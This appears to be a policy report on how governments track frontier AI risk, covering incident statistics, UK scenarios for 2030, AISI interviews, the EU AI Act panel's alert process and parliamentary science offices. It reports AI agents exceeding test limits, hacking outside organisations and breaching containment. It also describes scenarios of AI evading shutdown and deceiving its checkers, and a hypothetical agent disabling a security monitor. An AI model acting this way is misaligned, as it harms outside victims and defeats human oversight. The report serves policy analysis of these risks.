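The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Britain has no equivalent law, and AISI can investigate only the models it has access to. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes September reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Anthropic had also told AISI that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister,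 Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all.

### Why incident counts are not rates

It is hard to tell from the number of such incidents whether AI is becoming more or less dangerous. The first difficulty is deciding what to count. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page treats everything that happened in AISI's test as one incident. AISI counts 10 runs and 19 actions, and says these actions belong to "a few connected behaviours". All of these ways of counting are reasonable, but a chart that mixed them would be meaningless.

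The OECD's incident monitor has a different problem, because it builds its entries from news stories with the help of AI. OECD's *US Government Flags Anthropic's Mythos AI as National Security Risk* (2026) covers a government's decision to label a model as a risk. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) covers unauthorised access, and the entry notes that the article behind it described no actual harm. Both may belong in a monitor of possible dangers, but if journalists write twice as many stories about AI next year, the number of entries will probably rise even if AI systems behave no worse.

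Calculating an incident rate also requires the total number of tasks that AI agents carry out, which companies don't publish. Suppose that companies run a million agent tasks in January and report 10 incidents, then run four million in June and report 20. The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate has halved. Companies also differ in how hard they search for incidents, so a careful company that reads its logs may look worse than one that never checks.

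AISI does know how many tests it ran, and Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10–36%. But some agents used material that others had left behind, so the runs weren't fully independent and the true uncertainty is larger. The figure also applies only to one cyber exercise with open internet access and no filters, so it is almost no guide to how often Mythos 5 would misbehave for an ordinary business customer.

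Anthropic's later experiment gave a very different number. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines an incident that had already happened, and the replays started from a chosen point in the incident's transcript. They are good evidence that Mythos 5 was more likely than the other models to attack from that point, but they can't show how often a model would reach it.

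## Scenarios and expert interviews

Tests, trend lines and incident reports describe existing AI systems. Ministers planning medical training or tax reform also need some idea of what AI will be like in five years. Nobody can measure that, so the British government has asked experts. GO-Science has built two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030, and AISI has interviewed researchers about what current models still can't do. The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has also published scenarios.

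### How GO-Science chose its first five scenarios

GO-Science began this work in 2023 and had to hurry to prepare something for the Bletchley summit. Its paper *Future Risks of Frontier AI* was an annex to the government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*. The full scenarios drew on the same evidence and consultation of over 70 experts from universities, industry and government. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is dated January 2024, but the government didn't publish it until April 2025. Reasoning models had appeared in the meantime, so the scenarios were out of date in some respects by the time they were published.

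The team started with 27 important but uncertain factors, such as whether models would learn to improve themselves and whether chips would stay scarce. It grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each one, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For access, one outcome was that a few big technology companies control the best models, and the other was that start-ups and open-source developers compete with them.

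Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. That is too many to write up, and some make little sense. The team therefore went through all the pairs of outcomes from different uncertainties and picked out those that could hardly occur together. This takes 40 comparisons, but each is much simpler than judging whether a whole scenario is plausible.

The experts thought that countries would find it difficult to cooperate if nobody controlled access to AI. Governments can agree on rules for three companies that keep their models on their own servers, but those rules achieve little if anyone can download an equally good model. If the team therefore rules out open access with high global cooperation, it removes every combination that contains this pair, whatever happens to capability, safety and use. Those three uncertainties have 2³ = 8 combinations, so the team removes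 eight of the 32, leaving 24. If it also rules out high cooperation with unsafe AI, it removes only four more, because the other four combinations with that pair also have open access and have already been removed.

The real exercise left 13 combinations. Experts then chose the final five by voting for those they found most diverse and interesting. None of the five scores above 3 out of 5 for cooperation, so none combines open access with high cooperation.

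The cutting step removes only the least coherent combinations, so the final scenarios are not necessarily the most coherent ones. In "AI Disappoints", for example, AI improves slowly, big companies control access, and safety is good, although the experts had said that slow improvement fits best with open access and worse safety. This mismatch is consistent with the aim of covering a wide range of futures. But it makes "plausible" a weak claim, since GO-Science used the word for scenarios that the experts generally felt could happen.

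GO-Science also left new UK policies out of the scenarios so that officials could test their own ideas against them. It deliberately included no scenario that was largely favourable. When researchers showed the five scenarios to members of the public, people preferred AI Disappoints, in which society and jobs would still exist.

### The five scenarios of 2026

GO-Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) on 15 June, with an entirely rewritten set of scenarios. It produced them with AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Officials from across government took part in workshops, and the outside advisers and reviewers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Diane Coyle.

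GO-Science now uses six uncertainties because it separated job losses from adoption, which the old scheme tended to blur. A company can use AI heavily without dismissing anyone. Each uncertainty has a scale from 1 to 5, whose ends are the limits of what GO-Science considers plausible by 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means AI that is substantially better than the models of 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
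|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In the Slow Burn scenario, progress slows after 2028 as computing power and specialised data run short. AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, but people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. Investors lose confidence in 2028, which holds back the economy for a while. Most organisations give AI little freedom to act, and job losses mainly affect junior staff.

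In the Open Frontier scenario, the level of technology is the same, but open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones. Both businesses and criminals can adapt open-weight models cheaply. Chinese systems are the default outside the United States and Europe. Operators occasionally lose control of an AI system, which then gathers resources and evades shutdown.

In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of the work of a remote office worker. People stay involved in most tasks, partly for legal and social reasons and partly because computing power is scarce. Unemployment is stable and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. Dangerous incidents have persuaded Britain's allies to agree on safety standards.

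Transformation Economy assumes equally capable AI, but two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and most firms replace staff instead of expanding. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and much of the profit goes abroad.

In the Take-Off scenario, AI automates AI research and outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The economy grows fast even though unemployment is higher than in a recession. The leading system has picked up hidden goals during training, including resisting human control, and deceives the people who check it. The United States is racing China and dismisses warnings.

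Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are probably the most useful pair for an official to compare. AI is equally capable in both, but job losses score 2 in one and 4 in the other, so a department can see how much depends on market structure and employers' choices. However, Augmented Growth doesn't quite fit GO-Science's rule against including UK policy. The countries that set safety standards in it include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs, so the scenario presumably assumes some action by the British government.

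The five scenarios are also a very small sample of the 15,625 (5⁶) combinations that six five-point scales allow. GO-Science says it used the same method as in 2023, but it describes no second vote and seems to have chosen among the combinations through research, workshops and peer review.

### What changed between the editions

GO-Science matches each new scenario with the most similar old one in an annex:

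| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Main changes GO-Science reports |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | Access up from 1 to 2, adoption down from 2 to 1 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | Capability down from 3 to 1, more attention to opportunities |
| Augmented Growth | None; it takes the place of Unpredictable Advanced AI | New scenario, with capable and mostly safe AI |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Adoption up from 3 to 5 |
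| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Safety down from 4 to 1, cooperation down from 2 to 1 |

The annex isn't entirely reliable. It gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, but the scenario itself has a 3. It also omits the fall in the workforce scenario's capability score from 4 to 3.

The capability scores in the two editions aren't comparable, because GO-Science changed what they mean. In the first edition, the lowest score described a system limited to "call and response", which acts only when prompted. In the second, it describes a system that can plan and delegate work to other AI agents. Open Frontier's fall from 3 to 1 therefore means that progress is slow by the standards of 2026, not that its AI is weaker than the AI in the Wild West.

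GO-Science also raised the upper end of its scenarios. In the first edition, it treated superintelligence as a "wildcard", a shock that it considered possible but not likely by 2030. It defined superintelligence as an AI system that improves itself repeatedly until it surpasses all humans at everything. Rapid self-improvement is now part of Take-Off, one of the five main scenarios, although the AI in it falls slightly short of that definition.

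At the lower end, GO-Science dropped the AI Disappoints scenario because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even if the models barely improve, companies can find new ways to build them into products. Slow Burn keeps unhappy investors and patchy adoption but assumes much better AI. The change was reasonable after three years of fast progress, but it means that officials who use the scenarios will never have to consider what happens if progress stops.

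The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four kinds of scenario, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Its abstract describes all four as plausible on current evidence. Among GO-Science's scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier correspond to slowing progress, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy to continuing progress, and Take-Off to acceleration, but none corresponds to a stall. The two publications are only four months apart, so new evidence probably doesn't explain the difference.

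The OECD's scheme is simpler because it sorts scenarios only by the speed of progress. That makes it less useful to a health or employment ministry, which would have to work out the consequences itself. The two projects are also not fully independent. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's first author, is among the outside experts GO-Science thanks for advice or review. The OECD says its paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and GO-Science cites that report. Agreement among these documents therefore does not amount to separate confirmation.

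### AISI's interviews on what AI still can't do

Whether progress stalls depends partly on whether developers can fix current models' remaining weaknesses with existing methods. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, published on 23 October 2025, summarises a study of this question. The researchers asked what stands between current models and AI that could automate most cognitive work, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI).

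*Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues) combines a literature review with interviews of experts inside and outside AISI and a workshop for AISI's own research staff. AISI's summary doesn't give the number of people interviewed. Most of them believe that developers can reach AGI by continuing to scale up large language models with more computing power and data, while other experts think that it will take a fundamentally new approach. AISI favored the first group because it wanted to know what could delay AGI in the relatively near future.

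AISI's choice of experts makes sense for a study of near-term obstacles, and AISI warns that the study doesn't represent the full range of opinion. But readers can't use it to judge whether scaling will be enough, because if nine in ten interviewees say it will, this may only reflect whom AISI invited. GO-Science cited the study in its 2026 edition to argue that AGI could arrive before 2030 if current techniques scale quickly enough. It also gave the opposite possibility, citing other sources, but didn't mention how AISI had chosen its experts.

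Heitmann and colleagues identified eight indicators of progress. AISI's summary covers six limitations:

| Limitation | Why it matters | A sign of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks whose results are hard to check | Developers can't easily reward good answers in training | AI wins an essay prize with human judges |
| Long tasks | Real projects can take days or weeks | Time horizons keep rising, including outside software |
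| Messy surroundings | Workers deal with other people and unexpected problems | AI does well in field trials |
| Reliability | Small errors add up over a long task | Fewer false statements and failures in long chains of reasoning |
| Adaptability | People learn on the job | Models that update themselves work outside the laboratory |
| Original insight | Research needs new ideas | Leading journals accept papers written by AI |

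The field trials included Anthropic's Project Vend, in which the company put its Claude model in charge of a vending machine. Claude failed to make a profit. The trial is a useful complement to standard tests because a model that writes excellent code may still be bad at running a small business.

A small improvement in reliability on each step can turn an AI agent that usually fails at long tasks into one that usually succeeds. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its errors, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. This sensitivity to small improvements is one reason experts find it hard to predict when AI will be able to do a particular job.

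Most interviewees agreed that current models produce too little original scientific insight. They disagreed about continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after release. Some thought AGI would be impossible without it. Others may expect substitutes to be enough, and AISI lists models that can take in more information at once and faster ways to adapt a model to a particular job as two candidates. If continual learning is essential and needs a research breakthrough, forecasts that extrapolate from today's models will predict AGI too early.

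The study's description of the models soon became outdated. In October 2025, AISI wrote that people still had the advantage on tasks that take more than a few hours, though it said this could soon change. By February 2026, according to METR's figures in the new GO-Science report, the best models had a 50% success rate on software tasks of about 12 hours. The study's list of indicators has held up better because readers can check the indicators again each year.

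### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

GO-Science doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are in either edition. In the 2026 edition, it says likelihoods are outside the report's scope and argues that scenarios suit "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know the outcomes or even the range of possibilities. It believes more data and calculation can't resolve that kind of uncertainty. Probabilities might also lead officials to prepare only for the most likely future.

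There are also practical reasons not to give the scenarios probabilities. GO-Science expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios, so the five can't have probabilities that add up to 100%. A detailed story is also very unlikely to come true in every detail. If a scenario has six features and each has an independent 50% chance, all six will occur together less than 2% of the time. A minister who saw "2%" next to Take-Off might dismiss the scenario, even if its most dangerous features were fairly likely. Finally, any probability would describe a world that GO-Science doesn't expect, because the scenarios leave out new UK policies and GO-Science's first edition called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

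Forecasting researchers object that nobody can score a statement without a probability. They often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. After enough forecasts, the scores show whose judgement to trust. Nobody can score GO-Science's finding that AI "could cause significant labour displacement by 2030", because it is compatible with mass unemployment and with none. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has long argued that such wording lets experts claim they were right whatever happens.

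Officials also can't weigh costs against benefits without some idea of how likely each scenario is. Suppose a £100 million programme would save £2 billion in Take-Off and nothing in the other scenarios. It is worth the money if Take-Off has more than a 5% chance. A stress test (trying out a policy in each scenario) would show that the programme helps in one scenario out of five, but not whether to pay for it. Officials wouldn't need a precise forecast, only some reason to think the chance is well above or below 5%.

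Governments have much less need for probabilities when a policy works in all five scenarios. Better training for the staff who respond to cyber-attacks would probably help in all five. But governments must also decide whether to adopt expensive measures that help in only one or two scenarios, and the forecasters have the stronger case on those decisions.

GO-Science still judges how likely some outcomes are, but without giving numbers. In its 2026 findings, it expects a few companies to go on dominating frontier AI, whereas in its Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete. GO-Science evidently thinks this part of Open Frontier is less likely than the alternative, but readers have to compare two distant passages to find that out. The first edition reported that many experts considered existential risks very unlikely. The second says that AI could cause "potentially even existential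 harms" without government intervention, but readers can't tell whether GO-Science now thinks the danger is greater.

The labels for the speed of progress are also vague. GO-Science says that AI progress "continues" in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, where AI can do tasks that would take a person a month or longer. It quotes METR's time horizon for software as rising from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling roughly every three months. Elsewhere it gives the doubling time as about seven months. A working month of 167 hours is nearly four doublings longer than 12 hours, so the best models would reach it in early 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one. If they reached it only in 2030, progress would have slowed relative to both rates, at least in software, but would still fit GO-Science's description of continued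 progress.

The two approaches can work together if forecasters put probabilities on specific developments instead of whole scenarios. In Transformation Economy, for instance, open-weight models are about 18 months behind the frontier, far more than any official estimate in 2026. Forecasters could estimate the probability that the lag will exceed a year by the end of 2028, and anyone could score them afterwards. This would be a small step, because GO-Science already advises officials to ask what they would need to measure to know which future they were heading towards. The OECD's four speeds of progress would be even easier to use because, if defined precisely, they would be mutually exclusive and their probabilities could add up to 100%.

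Because the scenarios have no published probabilities, departments have to supply their own. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed highly capable AI and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off.

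## Expert alerts under the EU AI Act

If a majority of the experts on the EU's scientific panel suspect that a general-purpose AI model is dangerous, they can send the AI Office a qualified alert. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its legal powers. Governments otherwise don't have to act on test results or scenarios, and no law requires anyone to respond to a worrying finding that AISI or CAISI passes on.

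### Who sits on the panel

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The European Commission chooses the experts through an open call, for renewable two-year terms. It asked applicants for a PhD or equivalent experience. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of those countries should have at least one member, if a suitable person applies, and none may have more than three.

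The European Commission lists the 60 current members by name and nationality. Eleven, one below the limit, come from other countries, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada. Most members work at universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish specialist in AI risk, chairs the panel. The quotas give every member state a reason to trust the panel, but they leave few places for Americans and Britons, who do much of the world's testing of frontier models.

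During their term, members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any interests that might compromise them, including any that arise through close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. These rules allow some ties to the industry. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models before release. Relying on disclosure makes sense for such ties, because a stricter rule would have shut out many of the people who know most about testing frontier models.

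The rules don't require panel members to be independent of the AI Office. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the office appointed Alessandro Abate of Oxford University as its Lead Scientific Adviser. He was still listed as a panel member in November. If he holds both posts, he could vote for an alert and then advise the office on how to respond to it, unless he recuses himself.

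The AI Office can ask the panel to advise on how to evaluate models and on which ones pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. National authorities that police AI products can also ask the panel for help. For each task, the Commission may appoint a lead author, called a rapporteur, and two contributors. The Commission pays them if the AI Office requested the work. Members can also prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation then provides only for their expenses and not for a fee.

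### How an alert works

Article 90 of the Act lets the panel issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the Commission can also designate an equally capable model that took fewer. An alert could therefore bring a powerful model under the stricter rules even if its developer had found a way to train it with fewer calculations.

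The alert must give a point of contact at the developer, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. It can include evidence that members gathered themselves. The panel needs a reason to suspect a risk but doesn't have to prove that the model has harmed anyone.

More than half of all members must vote for the alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel. Abstentions count against it, so if only 40 members take part, more than three-quarters of them must agree. The panel's rules could make approval easier through a "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline.

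Members may first want to see the company's internal test results. A rapporteur with the support of a third of the panel (20 members) can ask the AI Office to obtain the results, but must show that the task is impossible without them. The office has two weeks to decide. If it agrees, the Commission asks the company for the information, but only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read it. The other 57 members would have to vote based largely on what those three tell them.

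The office's own two-week period begins when it has a complete alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the period begins only when it has the answer. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation requires the office to give reasons for refusing a request for data, but not for closing an alert.

If the office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request information (Article 91), evaluate the model, with the help of panel members if necessary (Article 92), and ask the developer to make the model safer, restrict it or withdraw it (Article 93). Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, points out that a developer can be fined just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation.

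### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that maintains computer systems, and electricity network operators in six EU countries use it. A panel member who studies software security finds in her own experiments that the agent sometimes switches off a security monitor to finish a job sooner. Two of the operators tell her they have seen it too. The risk is concrete, because she can describe and reproduce the behaviour, and it affects several countries. She drafts an alert with two colleagues.

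| Date | Step | Source of the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The member notices the behaviour | Assumed |
| 22 March | 34 of the 60 members vote for the alert | Assumed |
| 5 April | The AI Office asks the panel for the operators' logs | Last day of the office's two weeks |
| 12 April | The panel sends the logs | Assumed |
| 26 April | The office informs the AI Board and sends the company an information request | Last day of the new two weeks |
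| 17 May | The company answers, but leaves out its own test results | Assumed deadline of three weeks |
| 28 June | Experts finish an evaluation and confirm the problem | Assumed to take six weeks |
| 12 July | The company promises a fix, and the Commission makes the promise binding | Assumed |

The process takes 19 weeks, and the regulation's time limits cover only four of them. The company could easily release a new version of the agent in that time. If the members had asked for the company's test results before voting, the process might have taken five weeks longer, but their alert would have been stronger.

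The office could also have closed the alert on 26 April, perhaps because it thought the operators had set up the agent badly. The regulation would not stop the panel from sending a new alert with better evidence.

### What the panel and the AI Office have done

The Commission took almost nine months to choose the panel's members. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on selection of experts for Scientific Panel*. The Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The panel had held its first meeting by the end of July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

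By early September, the news site Euractiv had reported that the Commission had used those powers for the first time, asking some developers about their security practices. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission didn't name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

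These requests may not have been binding. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission can send either a simple request or one based on a formal decision, and it hasn't disclosed which kind OpenAI and Anthropic received. The article also reports that the Commission had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty.

The panel's first urgent work arose from the summer's incidents. On 9 October, Virkkunen met the panel for a special meeting on models escaping human control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says that both companies had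 voluntarily handed over documents but that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

The dates in these reports are not quite consistent. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that on 6 November the office had sent its specific questions about the incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The October reports were therefore probably about the broader requests for information on security, outside testing and how companies monitor the use of their models.

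The panel contributed some of the incident questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment, state whether each case affected the EU, and describe what they had changed since. At that meeting, on 23 November, members also began planning work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

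The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, and some lawyers conclude that the agents' attacks fall under the exemption. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who disagrees. He accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but argues that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. His reading fits the law's purpose, because victims suffer the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But the lawyers have a serious argument based on the text, and a court may have to settle the question. If the lawyers are right, an alert about an unreleased model might have no legal effect.

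The Commission's announcements about the panel up to 25 November mention no qualified alert or formal opinion. The panel may still have sent an alert, because the regulation doesn't list alerts among the documents the secretariat must publish. It requires publication only of the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where that would reveal confidential material.

The panel's members may not consider current models safe, even if there has been no alert. The AI Office was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic with the panel's help, so an alert about the same incidents would have added little. An alert would matter more if the office had missed a danger or didn't want to pursue it.

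### How the Commission follows AI itself

Besides the panel and developers' own incident reports, the AI Office can draw on three channels it opened in the summer: a complaints tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and one for companies that build products on another developer's model and suspect that developer of breaking the rules. Whistleblowers may be especially useful because they can describe tests that the company never reported.

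Outside specialists help the office, including METR, which the Commission hired to look for signs that models are evading human oversight (The Irish Times, 2026). The office also discusses forecasting with the companies that have signed its code of practice. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting on how developers should estimate when their models will reach higher levels of capability. If the companies put dates on those estimates and share them, the office could check them against later models.

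At the AI Board's November meeting, the Commission and the member states reviewed the latest AI capabilities, incidents and progress in automating AI research. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* lists these topics but gives no figures or conclusions, so outsiders can learn little from it about how fast the Commission thinks AI is improving.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, runs the panel's secretariat with the AI Office. The JRC also monitors broader trends, and since 2018 its AI Watch project has tracked topics such as AI companies, research, investment and adoption in Europe. Its 2025 *Generative AI Outlook Report* covers the technology's effects on the economy, society and EU policy. This work can help officials see where European industry is falling behind. But the panel can't tell from a count of companies or patents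 whether a new model can escape from a test environment, so it also needs evaluations and incident reports.

In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced joint work with Canada, Britain and other partners on evaluation and early warning, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). The EU could gain a lot from this, because Britain's AISI has years of test results and the scientific panel has only just started.

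### Criticisms and replies

Critics called the Commission too slow even before its powers began. The Digital SME Alliance, a lobby for small technology firms, described Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack as "silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, wanted the office to act early against the few developers of the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

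Criticism of the Commission for staying silent was a little unfair, because it couldn't compel anyone to answer in July, and The Financial Express reported that its officials said on 31 July they were already in talks with both companies. The delay after that is harder to defend. By Virkkunen's account, the Commission sent its specific questions three months after its powers began and almost four months after the attack. She replies that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that investigations may follow.

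Staffing is probably part of the problem. The office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. These staff have to follow developers in countries from America to China and cover copyright as well as safety. The panel gives the office expertise that it could hardly hire full-time, but panel members have other jobs and can't read a company's logs every day.

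The office has also struggled to get access to models and information. Before August, it spent months asking for Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company agreed to share only in June. A Commission spokesman told reporters that the new powers would secure access if needed, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The powers should help when the office knows what to ask for and the company has kept the relevant logs. But Virkkunen admitted in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She said that although companies do report incidents, the Commission lacks an overall picture and the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

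Panel members also cannot request company data unless the Commission has appointed them as rapporteur. A member who starts an alert without that appointment must rely on public information, her own tests and whatever people tell her. The Commission limits access because the data may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. That justifies strict rules on who may read the data, but not letting the Commission choose who may request it, since the panel might want to warn about something the Commission has overlooked.

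There are good reasons to keep a new alert secret, since publishing it might show people how to misuse a model or damage a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong. Neither risk applies to the number of alerts received and the number closed without action, which the Commission could publish every year. US pressure makes publishing these figures more important. President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google in July, and under the present rules the office could close an alert about an American model without explaining why to the panel or the public.

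## Research reviews written for parliaments

Members of the European Parliament have to judge how well the Commission enforces the AI Act, as Congress has to judge CAISI and British MPs have to judge AISI. Few of these legislators could judge the quality of a technical evaluation of a frontier model. Many parliaments therefore rely on their own science offices, which serve legislators of all parties rather than ministers and send drafts to outsiders for comment.

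### The American office that closed

The US Congress founded the first such office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. OTA published about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. The studies were thorough, but a major one often took well over a year, and critics complained that Congress had to vote before the results arrived. Republicans won both houses in 1994 and wanted to cut Congress's own spending. In 1995 they ended OTA's funding, which had been roughly $20 million a year.

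By then, several European parliaments had set up similar offices, which they kept. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gradually took over part of OTA's work and formed a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, covers policy and law.

### How the offices compare

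| Office | Staff | Who sets the topics | Typical time to publish | Examples of work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) | 13 permanent, plus about 30 PhD students a year for three months each | POST, advised by a cross-party board | 3–6 months | AI and employment (December 2025) |
| GAO's science and technology team | Part of an agency of over 3,000 | Mainly committees and members of Congress | Often a year or more for a full assessment; less for a short "Spotlight" | AI agents (September 2025) |
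| CRS | About 600 | Requests from Congress, and analysts who anticipate them | Days or weeks for a short brief | The June 2026 order on frontier models |
| European Parliament's research service and its science panel, STOA | Several hundred in the service; 27 members on the panel | Members' requests and the legislative agenda; the panel chooses its own studies | Weeks for a briefing, many months for a commissioned study | Briefings on the AI Act |
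| German Bundestag's technology assessment office (TAB) | A small research team | Bundestag committees | Up to two years for a major study | Background paper on ChatGPT (April 2023) |
| French parliamentary science office (OPECST) | 18 deputies and 18 senators, with a small secretariat | Requests from within parliament | Often a year or more | Report on generative AI (November 2024) |

The offices differ most in who writes their reports. In France, deputies and senators lead the studies and make recommendations, which gives a report more political weight but makes it harder to present as neutral. The Bundestag contracts the work to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and STOA commissions many of its studies from outside researchers. POST and CRS use their own staff and make no recommendations. GAO's technology assessments fall in between, setting out policy options with the advantages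 and drawbacks of each.

Serving all parties affects which subjects these offices review. GAO (2026) addressed its April report on how agencies buy AI to senators from both parties. Individual members also request reviews. Nextgov lists a request from Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, for a review of hostile groups that use AI as a weapon, and one from Republican leaders on the House science committee for a review of AI regulation. It also reports that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, has again criticised GAO. OTA's neutrality did not stop the politicians who funded it from closing it.

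GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) describes a laboratory where staff try out new uses of AI, along with teams for foresight and horizon scanning. The laboratory is meant to develop tools for GAO's own staff, so it serves a very different purpose from AISI's cyber ranges.

### How POST writes a briefing

POST has published the clearest account of its methods. Bennett (2026), in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, explains how an office with eight research staff produces about 30 major briefings a year on topics from embryo research to electronic warfare. Bennett runs POST, so he is a good source on its procedures but a less independent one on its influence.

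POST collects topic suggestions from MPs, peers, its staff and its board. It ranks them by how much they would help Parliament's work, whether the timing is right, whether POST's method would add anything, and whether the parliamentary libraries already cover the subject. The board includes members of the main parties and scientists nominated by the national academies. However, POST's authors and head make the final decisions on topics and content, according to its *Editorial policy*.

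POST then announces the project and invites experts to send in evidence, usually for six to eight weeks. A PhD student on a 13-week placement does much of the research and drafting, supervised by a permanent staff member. In the first three weeks, the student reads enough to identify the main themes and the people worth talking to. Between weeks two and five, the student interviews up to 15 people from universities, companies, campaign groups and government. The first draft is due by week eight and can't exceed 3,600 words, excluding the summary and tables.

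Two colleagues from Parliament's research teams check the draft for impartiality. By week ten it goes to outside reviewers, who include the relevant government department and everyone named in the draft. They have ten working days to respond. The head of POST and a professional editor go through the final version in week 13.

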